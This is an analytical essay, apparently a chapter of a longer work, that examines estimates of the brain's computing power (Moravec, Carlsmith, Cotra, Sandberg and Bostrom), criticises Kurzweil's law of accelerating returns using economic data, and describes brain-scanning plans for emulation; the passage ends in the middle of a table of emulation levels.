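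The date depends much more on the rate of progress and on how much anyone will spend. Closing a millionfold gap takes forty years if computers improve a thousandfold every twenty years, and twenty years if they improve a thousandfold every ten. Moravec's first date, from 1974, was only ten years away because he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, with a million chips wired together for a few billion dollars. No such project took place, and in 1998 he argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

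### What the number is a number of

Moravec estimated the computing power needed for a machine that performs as well as a brain, not for an emulation or a detailed simulation in the strict sense. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons, with a million instructions per second for each group. If 10^14 instructions per second match 100 billion neurons, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions per second. A real neuron can send 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, which leaves one instruction per pulse. Moravec wrote that this was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron", so his estimate can't be used to predict when a computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron.

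Paul Hughes, another contributor to the peer commentary, argued that tiny tubes inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise Moravec's estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his estimate already included any mechanism that contributed to its output, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

In 1989 Moravec was dissatisfied with both of the approaches to developing efficient programs that Good had distinguished thirty years earlier. Artificial neural networks learned about as well as a slug. Conventional programs could prove theorems or diagnose diseases, but they lacked common sense, so a medical program given the symptoms of a faulty car might prescribe an antibiotic. He expected faster progress from robotics. Engineers would add abilities to robots a few at a time, in roughly the order in which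 animals had evolved them, occasionally looking to biology for hints. A robot would first learn from success and trouble, and later rehearse its actions in an internal simulation of the world. Customers would pay for each step by buying useful robots, and conventional AI would supply the reasoning at the end.

Moravec thinks AI is broadly on the schedule he predicted, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a new interview with him. But he had expected modular programs with functions that people coded, and he was surprised by how far neural networks got by learning their abilities from data.

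### Other counts of the brain's operations

Most other estimates start from the brain's parts. Ray Kurzweil, who treated the growth of computing power as one case of a general law of accelerating returns, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom list this figure in a table of earlier estimates, the highest of which is 10^28, for a brain that computes with the microtubules inside its cells. In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg grouped the cortex into 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons, with 10^14 links between columns and 100 pulses a second on each link. He got 10^16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

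Moravec thought counts of the brain's parts were not very useful, because what matters is the final computation, "not the fuss in doing it". Good had also suspected that a count of the brain's operations could overstate what intelligence requires. But a count of parts at least covers the whole brain, while Moravec measured one small piece and assumed that the rest was similar.

Sandberg and Bostrom's own 2008 estimates are of a different quantity, the computing power an emulation would need, which depends on the level of detail. If it is enough to track 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^13 connections between them, updated a hundred times a second, an emulation would need 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Simulating individual neurons that exchange pulses would take about 10^18 FLOP/s. To follow electrical changes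 along each neuron's branches, a computer would have to divide the brain into 10^15 compartments and perform 1,000 operations on each of them 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10^22 FLOP/s. Tracking single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

The most thorough survey is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. It draws on conversations with more than thirty experts and compares four methods.

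- The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method is Moravec's: it scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already match.
- The limit method starts from a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. A brain that runs on about 20 watts can erase at most some 7 × 10^21 bits a second.
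- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain, and Carlsmith treated it only briefly.

He relied mostly on the mechanistic method, which he thought made 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10^21. He put little weight on the retina because it differs from the rest of the brain, and because newer neural-network models of its neurons suggest that it may do more computing than Moravec's edge detectors captured, including some that nobody suspected in 1998.

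The table shows when each amount would have reached a personal computer if Moravec's 1989 trend had simply continued.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 | 2029 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2036 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 2042 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 2051 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, neurons that exchange pulses | 10^18 | 2062 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical changes within neurons | 10^22 | 2089 |

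The disputes about how to match the brain's performance change the projected date by a decade or two. Modelling the electrical behaviour of the brain's cells instead changes it by about half a century.

Later work has not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 pulses a second to get between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 and acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer". The number now serves mostly as a unit or a rough reference point. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15 to estimate how many artificial minds the world's computers could hold. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, multiplies the same figure by about thirty to set the computing power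 needed for the hardest human tasks, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient.

### Biological anchors

Carlsmith wrote his report partly to inform the work of his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast became known as "biological anchors". Cotra saw that producing a human-level program takes more than the hardware needed to run it. Developers train a machine-learning program by running it over and over on examples and adjusting it, which takes vastly more computing than using the finished program once. Cotra therefore estimated the total computation needed for training by comparing it with biological quantities, such as all the computation a brain does while a child grows up. *Hans Moravec*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the results as 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to run the program and about 10^33 operations in total to train it.

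Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in that time. Cotra's figure is a billion times that, on the assumption that machines learn far less from each operation than people do.

Moravec partly foresaw that training would take the most computation, although the wiki page suggests that he did not. In 1998 he predicted that big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process large sets of training data and that the makers would copy the result into every robot. But he left this out when he calculated the date, and a thousandfold was far too little by Cotra's reckoning. A machine performing 10^17 operations per second would need 300 million years to perform 10^33 operations.

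Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the mistake went deeper than training. According to the wiki page's summary, he argued that Moravec had assumed a computer needs as much processing power as a brain for general intelligence. In his view, brains and computers work so differently that there is no reason for the two figures to be equal, and a better biological anchor would have the same flaw. Yudkowsky is right that a computer's needs depend on its program, and that nobody knew the program in 1989 or 2020. His objection is weaker against the retina step, where Moravec counted instructions in existing programs, but it applies fully to the scaling factor.

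Carlsmith had already concluded, more modestly, that an estimate of this kind shows at most that a certain amount of computing is enough, given the right software, and that a more efficient program might need far less. Thinking machines could therefore appear before or after such hardware becomes cheap.

### McCarthy's objection

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed the field lacked ideas. By Moravec's account, McCarthy thought the computers of the day were already fast enough and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In his notes on an early version of the PDP-10 argument, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence "with even a billion times the present processing power". He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions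 to most AI problems were already known "simply false".

His best argument used Moravec's own numbers. If vision takes a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. A newer model would need nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a slow machine that saw as well as a person, but he could not.

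Moravec suggests that faster computers help researchers get ideas, because someone who waits two days for each picture can test very few programs. He compared AI with early aviation, where designers learned aerodynamics faster once they had engines strong enough to lift bad aeroplanes. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

In 1998 Moravec argued that AI programs ran on computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets shrank as fast as machines improved. When the power available to researchers began to double every year, he wrote, programs that read text, recognised speech and drove vehicles soon followed. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this evidence, arguing that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought those problems needed fast computers. Progress on them was therefore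 weak evidence about problems that depend on how much knowledge a program has. He added that if speed were the limit, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

In Moravec's simple model, a thousand researchers reached human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same budget took 14 years, if they could make all the discoveries. He doubted that they could, because progress also takes trial and error by many people. So he gave up the extreme version of his claim and kept a weaker one, that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

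### The hardware of 2026

Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast of about 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate". If anything, it was cautious. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in 2025 at $999, does about 5.6 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second, and more than 10^14 at the lower precision that neural networks use. About $1,000 of hardware therefore matches Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain, within the decade he named. By his figures, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Performance at that price has since improved a thousandfold every thirteen or fourteen years, faster than his 1989 trend but slower than his 1998 one.

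But Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, and a graphics card is fast only when it can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A sixteen-core desktop processor running at five billion cycles a second, with each core completing perhaps four instructions per cycle, executes about 3 × 10^11 instructions a second. At that rate, $1,000 still buys less than a hundredth of the computing power he estimated for a brain. In the 1998 exchange, a systems architect, Dan Clemmensen, had suggested that specialised chips might reach that level first. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was an example but thought its advantage "may be fleeting", though graphics hardware later made his forecast come true.

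The largest machines passed Moravec's estimate long ago. In 2020, when Carlsmith was writing, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and had cost about $1 billion. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has since reached 1.8 × 10^18, which is 18,000 times Moravec's estimate and 90 times Kurzweil's. It is also slightly more than Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would need if it only had to model neurons and their pulses, but more than 5,000 times too little if it also had to model the electrical changes within each neuron. The clusters on which companies train AI are faster still, though at lower precision. They have 100,000 or more chips that each do about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^20 together. Even a cluster ten times that size would need some 30,000 years to perform Cotra's 10^33 operations, so the AI models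 of 2026 must have taken far fewer operations to train.

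## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the objections to it

Ray Kurzweil treated the trend that Moravec extended as one case of his law of accelerating returns, which holds that both evolution and technology speed up because each advance helps produce the next. He proposed the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out at length in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). The first steps of life, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. Once DNA recorded which variations had worked, new animal body plans took only tens of millions of years. Technology continues the process because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and now design on other computers.

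No single technology can grow exponentially for ever. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off near its limits. At that point, he argues, inventors switch to a different method, and growth continues on a new S-curve. He calls this switch a paradigm shift. Computing had already gone through four such shifts, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

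Kurzweil thought that each technology would keep finding a successor, because technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity. Rabbits in a new habitat, by contrast, multiply only until they run out of food. He granted that matter and energy set a final limit on technology's growth, but he put that limit beyond the twenty-first century.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that the rate at which people changed their basic technical methods was doubling every decade, and that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year. By 2024, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he was applying the law mainly to information technologies.

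*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, describes the law as his proof that the singularity is inevitable. But he used one name for three claims that need different evidence:

- evolution as a whole, from the first cells to the computer, keeps speeding up;
- technology in general improves exponentially;
- computing gets exponentially cheaper.

### The double exponential

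Kurzweil's best data are about computing. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, beginning with those used in the 1890 US census. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth gives a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

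He explained the upward curve with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, because designers use computers. Then, with a and b as constants,

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dV/dt = abV.

This is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added the money spent on computing, which had itself grown exponentially, at a rate g. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to both spending and computing power, then, with k for the combined constants,

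dV/dt = k·e^(gt)·V, which gives V(t) = V0·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The growth rate is now k·e^(gt), which makes this a double exponential. The solution printed in Kurzweil's essay is slightly wrong, since its growth rate rises only in a straight line, but the curve he fitted to the data has the right form:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for the year 2000. Around 2023 it reaches 2 × 10^16, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

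The result depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative because, in practice, innovations multiply each other's effects, and his statement for Edge described innovation as "multiplicative, not additive". If his model had instead let each new piece of knowledge raise V by a fixed percentage, it would have given Moravec's equation, dV/dt = bV², even without growing budgets. The solution to that equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's assurance that growth rates stay finite depends on the assumption he called conservative.

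### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If the rate doubles every decade, then after t years it is 2^(t/10) times the starting rate, and the century's total is

∫ 2^(t/10) dt from 0 to 100 = (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

His larger figure appears if every decade counts in full at the speed it reaches only at its end:

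10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

The same shortcut reproduces his claim that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. Smooth growth would give 67 years' worth. The shortcut also produces his figure of 20 years for the whole twentieth century, where smooth growth gives about 14. These errors are small compared with the growth he claims, since a rate that doubles every decade produces about a thousand times as much progress in each century as in the one before, whichever method is used.

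Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years and the 20 after that only seven. In *Appendix L: Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd if continued. It would if each round took half as long as the last, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28, so infinite progress would arrive in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive rounds take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but by less each time, and they never converge on a single date.

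The unit, a "year of progress", is a bigger problem than the arithmetic because nobody has a way to measure it across all technology. When critics pressed him, Kurzweil pointed to a chart of how many years communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, took to reach mass use. Those times did shrink, but a phone can spread faster than a railway without changing the world more, and a handful of consumer products is a poor sample of technology as a whole.

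### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence about evolution as a whole is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten. Two billion years separate the origin of life from the first complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Plotted this way, the events lie close to a straight line.

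The biologist P. Z. Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of events, which counted the appearance of mammals, primates and humans as innovations. He said one could pick similar branching points in the ancestry of cows, and cows would then have kept pace with humans for the first few billion years.

Kurzweil answered that the line did not depend on his own selection. He plotted fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they formed a thicker version of the same line. The lists are not fully independent, since the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis compiled two of them. They may also share a bias, because all the compilers look back from the present, know the recent past in most detail and want to explain how people got here.

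A slight bias in choosing events is enough to produce the line. Suppose a compiler picks three events, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, from each tenfold stretch of time, such as three from between a billion and a hundred million years ago and three from between a thousand and a hundred years ago. Each event is then 0.46 times as far back as the one before it, so the gap between them is always 54 percent of the earlier event's age. Any events spaced this way form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The fifteen lists show that he didn't pick events to suit his theory, but they don't rebut Myers's objection.

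Kevin Drum, a blogger who otherwise agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines, noticed that the chart stopped some thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to that year and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening that year.

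The cause is the horizontal axis, which measures time back from the day someone draws the chart. If each gap between events is a fixed fraction of the time left before that day, infinitely many events must occur before it. This is hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity in the present. Franklin's version would have differed slightly from Kurzweil's, because moving the zero point by two centuries changes the spacing of the most recent events. But it hardly moves events older than a few thousand years, which make up most of the chart.

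Kurzweil told Drum that nobody should extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he called the extension "utterly invalid" and said that the charts showed only that evolution had accelerated in the past. He is right about the mathematics, but this is a large concession, because it means that a chart with "countdown" in its title doesn't show how much time remains until the singularity.

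The chart also cannot support Kurzweil's claim that the pace of change doubles every decade. At that rate, change a thousand years ago would have been 2^100 (about 10^30) times slower than today, and almost nothing would have happened in the whole earlier history of the universe. If the pace does double every decade, it can only have started doing so recently.

A later analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepts the hyperbolic pattern and finds that a very simple function fits the milestones well and goes to infinity around 2027. The function closely resembles Heinz von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population, a hyperbolic curve that actual growth later fell below. The paper still finds no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude near 2027.

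### Modis's missing milestones

Modis had merged thirteen of the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", and Kurzweil printed the result as a cleaner version of his chart. Modis drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is a constant divided by that time. He then fitted an exponential curve and a bell-shaped curve, which is the shape of an S-curve's growth rate. Each curve gave dates for future milestones.

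| Milestone | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The exponential called for five new milestones by 2021, and Modis could find none on the scale of the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

Kurzweil could fairly object that this is Drum's extension again. Modis's exponential rises with the number of the milestone, not with calendar time. Each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so the infinite series would have ended by about 2022. But the count also fits poorly with Kurzweil's own doubling. If basic innovations were arriving once every fourteen years in 1990, and the rate doubled every decade, about eight should have arrived between 1990 and 2021.

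The test is weak because one man, Modis, decides what counts as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he used a shorter series of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and counted AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the Internet. By that count, a milestone arrived some years before 2033, the date he had forecast from his bell-shaped curve. He now expects the next around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he again suggests that the flow of novelty may soon begin to slow.

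His evidence for a slowdown is also weak. In the original study, the two curves fitted about equally well except at the most recent point, and the bell curve peaked almost exactly where the data ended. The lists show that the gaps between events people consider important have shrunk enormously, but not whether they will keep shrinking.

### Technology in general

Someone who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent in that time. If technology in general had kept accelerating, the decades since should have brought far more change than that.

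The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that technical progress in the United States has slowed since 1970. He uses economists' usual measure of it, total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. It grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4 percent in the decade after that. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims it does, it would have risen sixteenfold between 1970 and 2010.

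Kurzweil answers that official statistics understate progress because they largely miss free products and improvements in quality. They do miss a lot, but they also missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics, so the error would have to have grown enormously since 1970 to hide an acceleration on his scale.

In a 2005 paper, the physicist Jonathan Huebner used more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology to calculate the rate of innovation per person worldwide, which peaked in 1873. His second measure, patents granted to US residents relative to population, peaked in 1915. Kurzweil dismissed the list of events as arbitrary, a criticism similar to the one Myers had made of Kurzweil's own list.

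Dividing by population is the more serious flaw, because Kurzweil's law concerns the total pace of change. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the total could rise while the rate per person fell. The decline in patents per person has since reversed. In 2019 US residents received about 500 patents per million people, compared with at most 430 in 1915. This gives Kurzweil little support, since a rise of less than a fifth in a century is hardly exponential, and changes in law and business strategy also affect the number of patents.

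### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, designed the most careful test of whether a singularity is approaching. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017), published in a journal in 2021, he asked how rapid progress in information technology would affect an economy and whether the early signs were visible.

The outcome of his model depends on how easily information and computers can replace other inputs, such as human labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use 1.25 percent more machines per worker, so spending on machines rises relative to wages. If the elasticity is below 1, spending on machines falls relative to wages, and the work that only people can do holds back the whole economy, however cheap computing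 becomes.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes a typical simulation in which the amount of labour is constant, technical progress makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

Once machines do nearly all the work, output is proportional to A·K, where K is the stock of capital and A its effectiveness. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, then, leaving out wear and tear, and with c as a constant,

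dK/dt = c·A·K, where A = e^(0.1t).

This is the same equation as Kurzweil's double exponential, but Nordhaus's economy must first reach the point where it applies, which can take a long time. With an elasticity of 1.25, a fall of 10 percent a year in the relative cost of machines raises the ratio of machine spending to wages by only about 2.5 percent a year, so the ratio takes 28 years to double.

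Nordhaus drew six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. By Hanson's account, four failed because the best estimates had the opposite sign to the one predicted. Productivity growth, for instance, should speed up as a singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. Capital's share of income should approach 100 percent, but in the United States it was still well under half, though it had been rising. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post summarising the tests, reports that he concluded there would be no singularity before 2100.

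US productivity growth has recently improved a little but is still well below the post-war rate. Output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, about 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, and about 1.8 percent from late 2019 to 2024.

These tests are good evidence that technology in general had not been accelerating in the way Kurzweil described. They are weaker evidence about the future, because in the model growth stays ordinary for decades while machines are a small part of the economy. The elasticity could also change if machines learned to do work that only people could do before. The recent acceleration in AI research is a reason to repeat the tests.

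### Moore's law and the missing knee

Moore's law began in 1965, when Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. Kurzweil preferred to track computing speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in design and can be measured for machines built before chips.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), Modis argued that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

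X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t0))),

where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and a the steepness. Growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow. Long before the midpoint the curve is almost identical to an exponential. The two differ by 15 percent when growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, and Modis thought that nobody could confuse them after that.

Modis disputed Kurzweil's claim that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because its apparent position depends on how much of the curve you plot. On an ordinary scale, a plot of ten doublings seems to turn sharply upwards at about the seventh, but if you plot twenty, the turn moves to about the seventeenth and the first ten look flat. Modis suggested that "knee" could only mean the moment when a growing technology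 starts to affect society seriously. In his examples, that happened at 7 to 13 percent of the technology's ceiling, leaving room for at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a singularity.

The point about the knee is correct, but the rule about ceilings has produced poor forecasts. Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold further. His latest data point, Intel's 2012 Poulson processor, had 3.1 billion. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 graphics processor, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. He also expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years, though he allowed for later growth in Africa, China and India. By 2022 well over half of the people outside the United States and the European Union were online.

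Modis also found that an S-curve fitted the total output of the US economy three times better than an exponential, with growth slowing from 2013 onwards. The yearly increase should then have peaked in 2013, the midpoint of the S-curve, but it was larger afterwards. In 2017 prices, output rose by about $290 billion a year between 2000 and 2013 and by about $500 billion a year between 2013 and 2024. Exponential growth on Earth must end eventually, but a curve fitted to the early part of that growth is a poor guide to when it will end.

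Kurzweil replied that new S-curves replace old ones. Modis answered that these successive S-curves lie within a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees that the larger curve must eventually level off, so the two men disagree about where the limit is, and neither has a way to measure it.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured the research effort behind Moore's law. Chip density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but doubling it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is evidence against the central mechanism in Kurzweil's law, that each advance makes the next one easier. If it did, a fixed number of researchers would have kept up the pace or increased it. In Kurzweil's model, growing budgets should have turned exponential growth into double exponential growth, but the chip industry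 needed them just to keep growth exponential.

Computing power per dollar has also fallen short of Kurzweil's own formula. The formula predicts 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. The $999 graphics card that matches Moravec's estimate for the brain does about 5.6 × 10^13, roughly 900 times fewer. Adjusting for inflation and counting the lower-precision calculations that neural networks use would close part of the gap. Starting from the formula's figure for 2000, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 21 months, while the formula predicts a doubling time of under 11 months by 2025.

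That is still an improvement of more than 20,000-fold in 25 years, and it continued through several changes of method, as Kurzweil had predicted. Of his three claims, the evidence supports only this one, and only as ordinary exponential growth that takes ever more effort to sustain.

Cheaper computing does not give a date for a singularity, though. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that what matters is when it reaches a level that transforms the world. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million followed the same curve but had far greater consequences.

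Kurzweil used the human brain as his benchmark for computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion around 2049. Without this benchmark, no point on his curve would have mattered more than any other. The benchmark covered only hardware. For the software, he wrote that the "most compelling scenario" was to scan a human brain and copy its design.

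## Scanning and copying the brain as a way to get the software

The idea of taking the software of intelligence from a brain is older than Kurzweil's version. In the late 1980s Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, was looking for a way around the uncertainty of AI research. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said that success might take 500 years or might be just around the corner, and nobody could show which. Since brains already exist, Merkle (1989) argued in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* that examining them "might well be faster" than working out the principles of intelligence from scratch, and he calculated what a complete examination would cost.

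### A billion dollars for one brain

Merkle proposed cutting a preserved human brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and passing them through electron microscopes. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, so he wanted an image made of points a tenth of that size. A brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres then contains

1,350 cm³ × 10^18 points per cm³ ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 points.

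A microscope has to send about 48,000 electrons through each point to get a clear enough image. Scanning the whole brain in three years would therefore take a total current of a tenth of an ampere, which 1,000 microscopes of the time could supply together. At half a million dollars each, the microscopes would use up half of a $1 billion budget. Merkle concluded that a full map of the brain's connections was "only a few decades away".

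The raw images would fill about 10^22 bits, more than he expected anyone to store within twenty years. Computers would therefore have to trace the neurons as the images came in, and keep only a stick figure of each cell and about 100 bits on each synapse.

This tracing was the weak point. In 1989 no program had reconstructed a piece of nerve tissue without human help, and people still do much of the checking. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the computer's tracing (reported in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). Merkle was optimistic about the imaging too. The Wellcome plan needed 20 microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has some 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's, so imaging one at the same rate would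 take 270,000 microscope-years, compared with the 3,000 Merkle had allowed.

Merkle also needed the pictures to show what each part does, and he had some reason to hope they would. Synapses that excite the next cell look different under the microscope from those that inhibit it, and synapses in trained sea snails look different from those in untrained ones. Special stains could mark the molecules that control a neuron's behaviour. He admitted that he was treating this question "all too briefly".

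### Copying the principles or copying the brain

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil imagined robots the size of blood cells travelling through the brain's capillaries and recording its neurons from close by. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, an online collection of replies to AI sceptics, reprints a passage from *The Singularity Is Near* in which he describes his "effective game plan" for getting the software, which was to capture the brain's "principles of operation" and run them on powerful enough computers.

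Engineers who followed Kurzweil's plan would have to understand what each brain region does. Sandberg and Bostrom examined a plan that avoids most of that work. Their 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford that Merkle attended. They hypothesized that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If so, a programmer with both could emulate the brain without knowing how it produces thoughts.

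They gave the example of neurons that oscillate in step, which some neuroscientists think is how the brain binds separate features into one concept. If the oscillations arise from the properties of single neurons and their connections, a correct model of those will oscillate too, even if the programmer doesn't know what the oscillations are for.

Sandberg and Bostrom added that emulation still requires some understanding. Researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and enough knowledge of the brain's behaviour to test the result. The local rules are also a kind of theory, but about cells and synapses, which biologists can study separately.

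### The 2008 roadmap

Copying a brain would begin with scanning. Technicians would fix a dead brain chemically, slice it and photograph the slices. Programs would then correct distortions, fill in damaged areas, trace each cell through the slices, find its synapses and estimate their strength. This stage, which the roadmap calls translation, would produce a model of that particular brain. In the last stage, simulation, a computer would run the model together with a simulated body and, probably, simulated surroundings.

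The resolution the scan needs depends on what the model has to include. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, and from level 4 on, each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The pulses of individual neurons and the changing state of synapses |
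| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | How proteins join into larger complexes |
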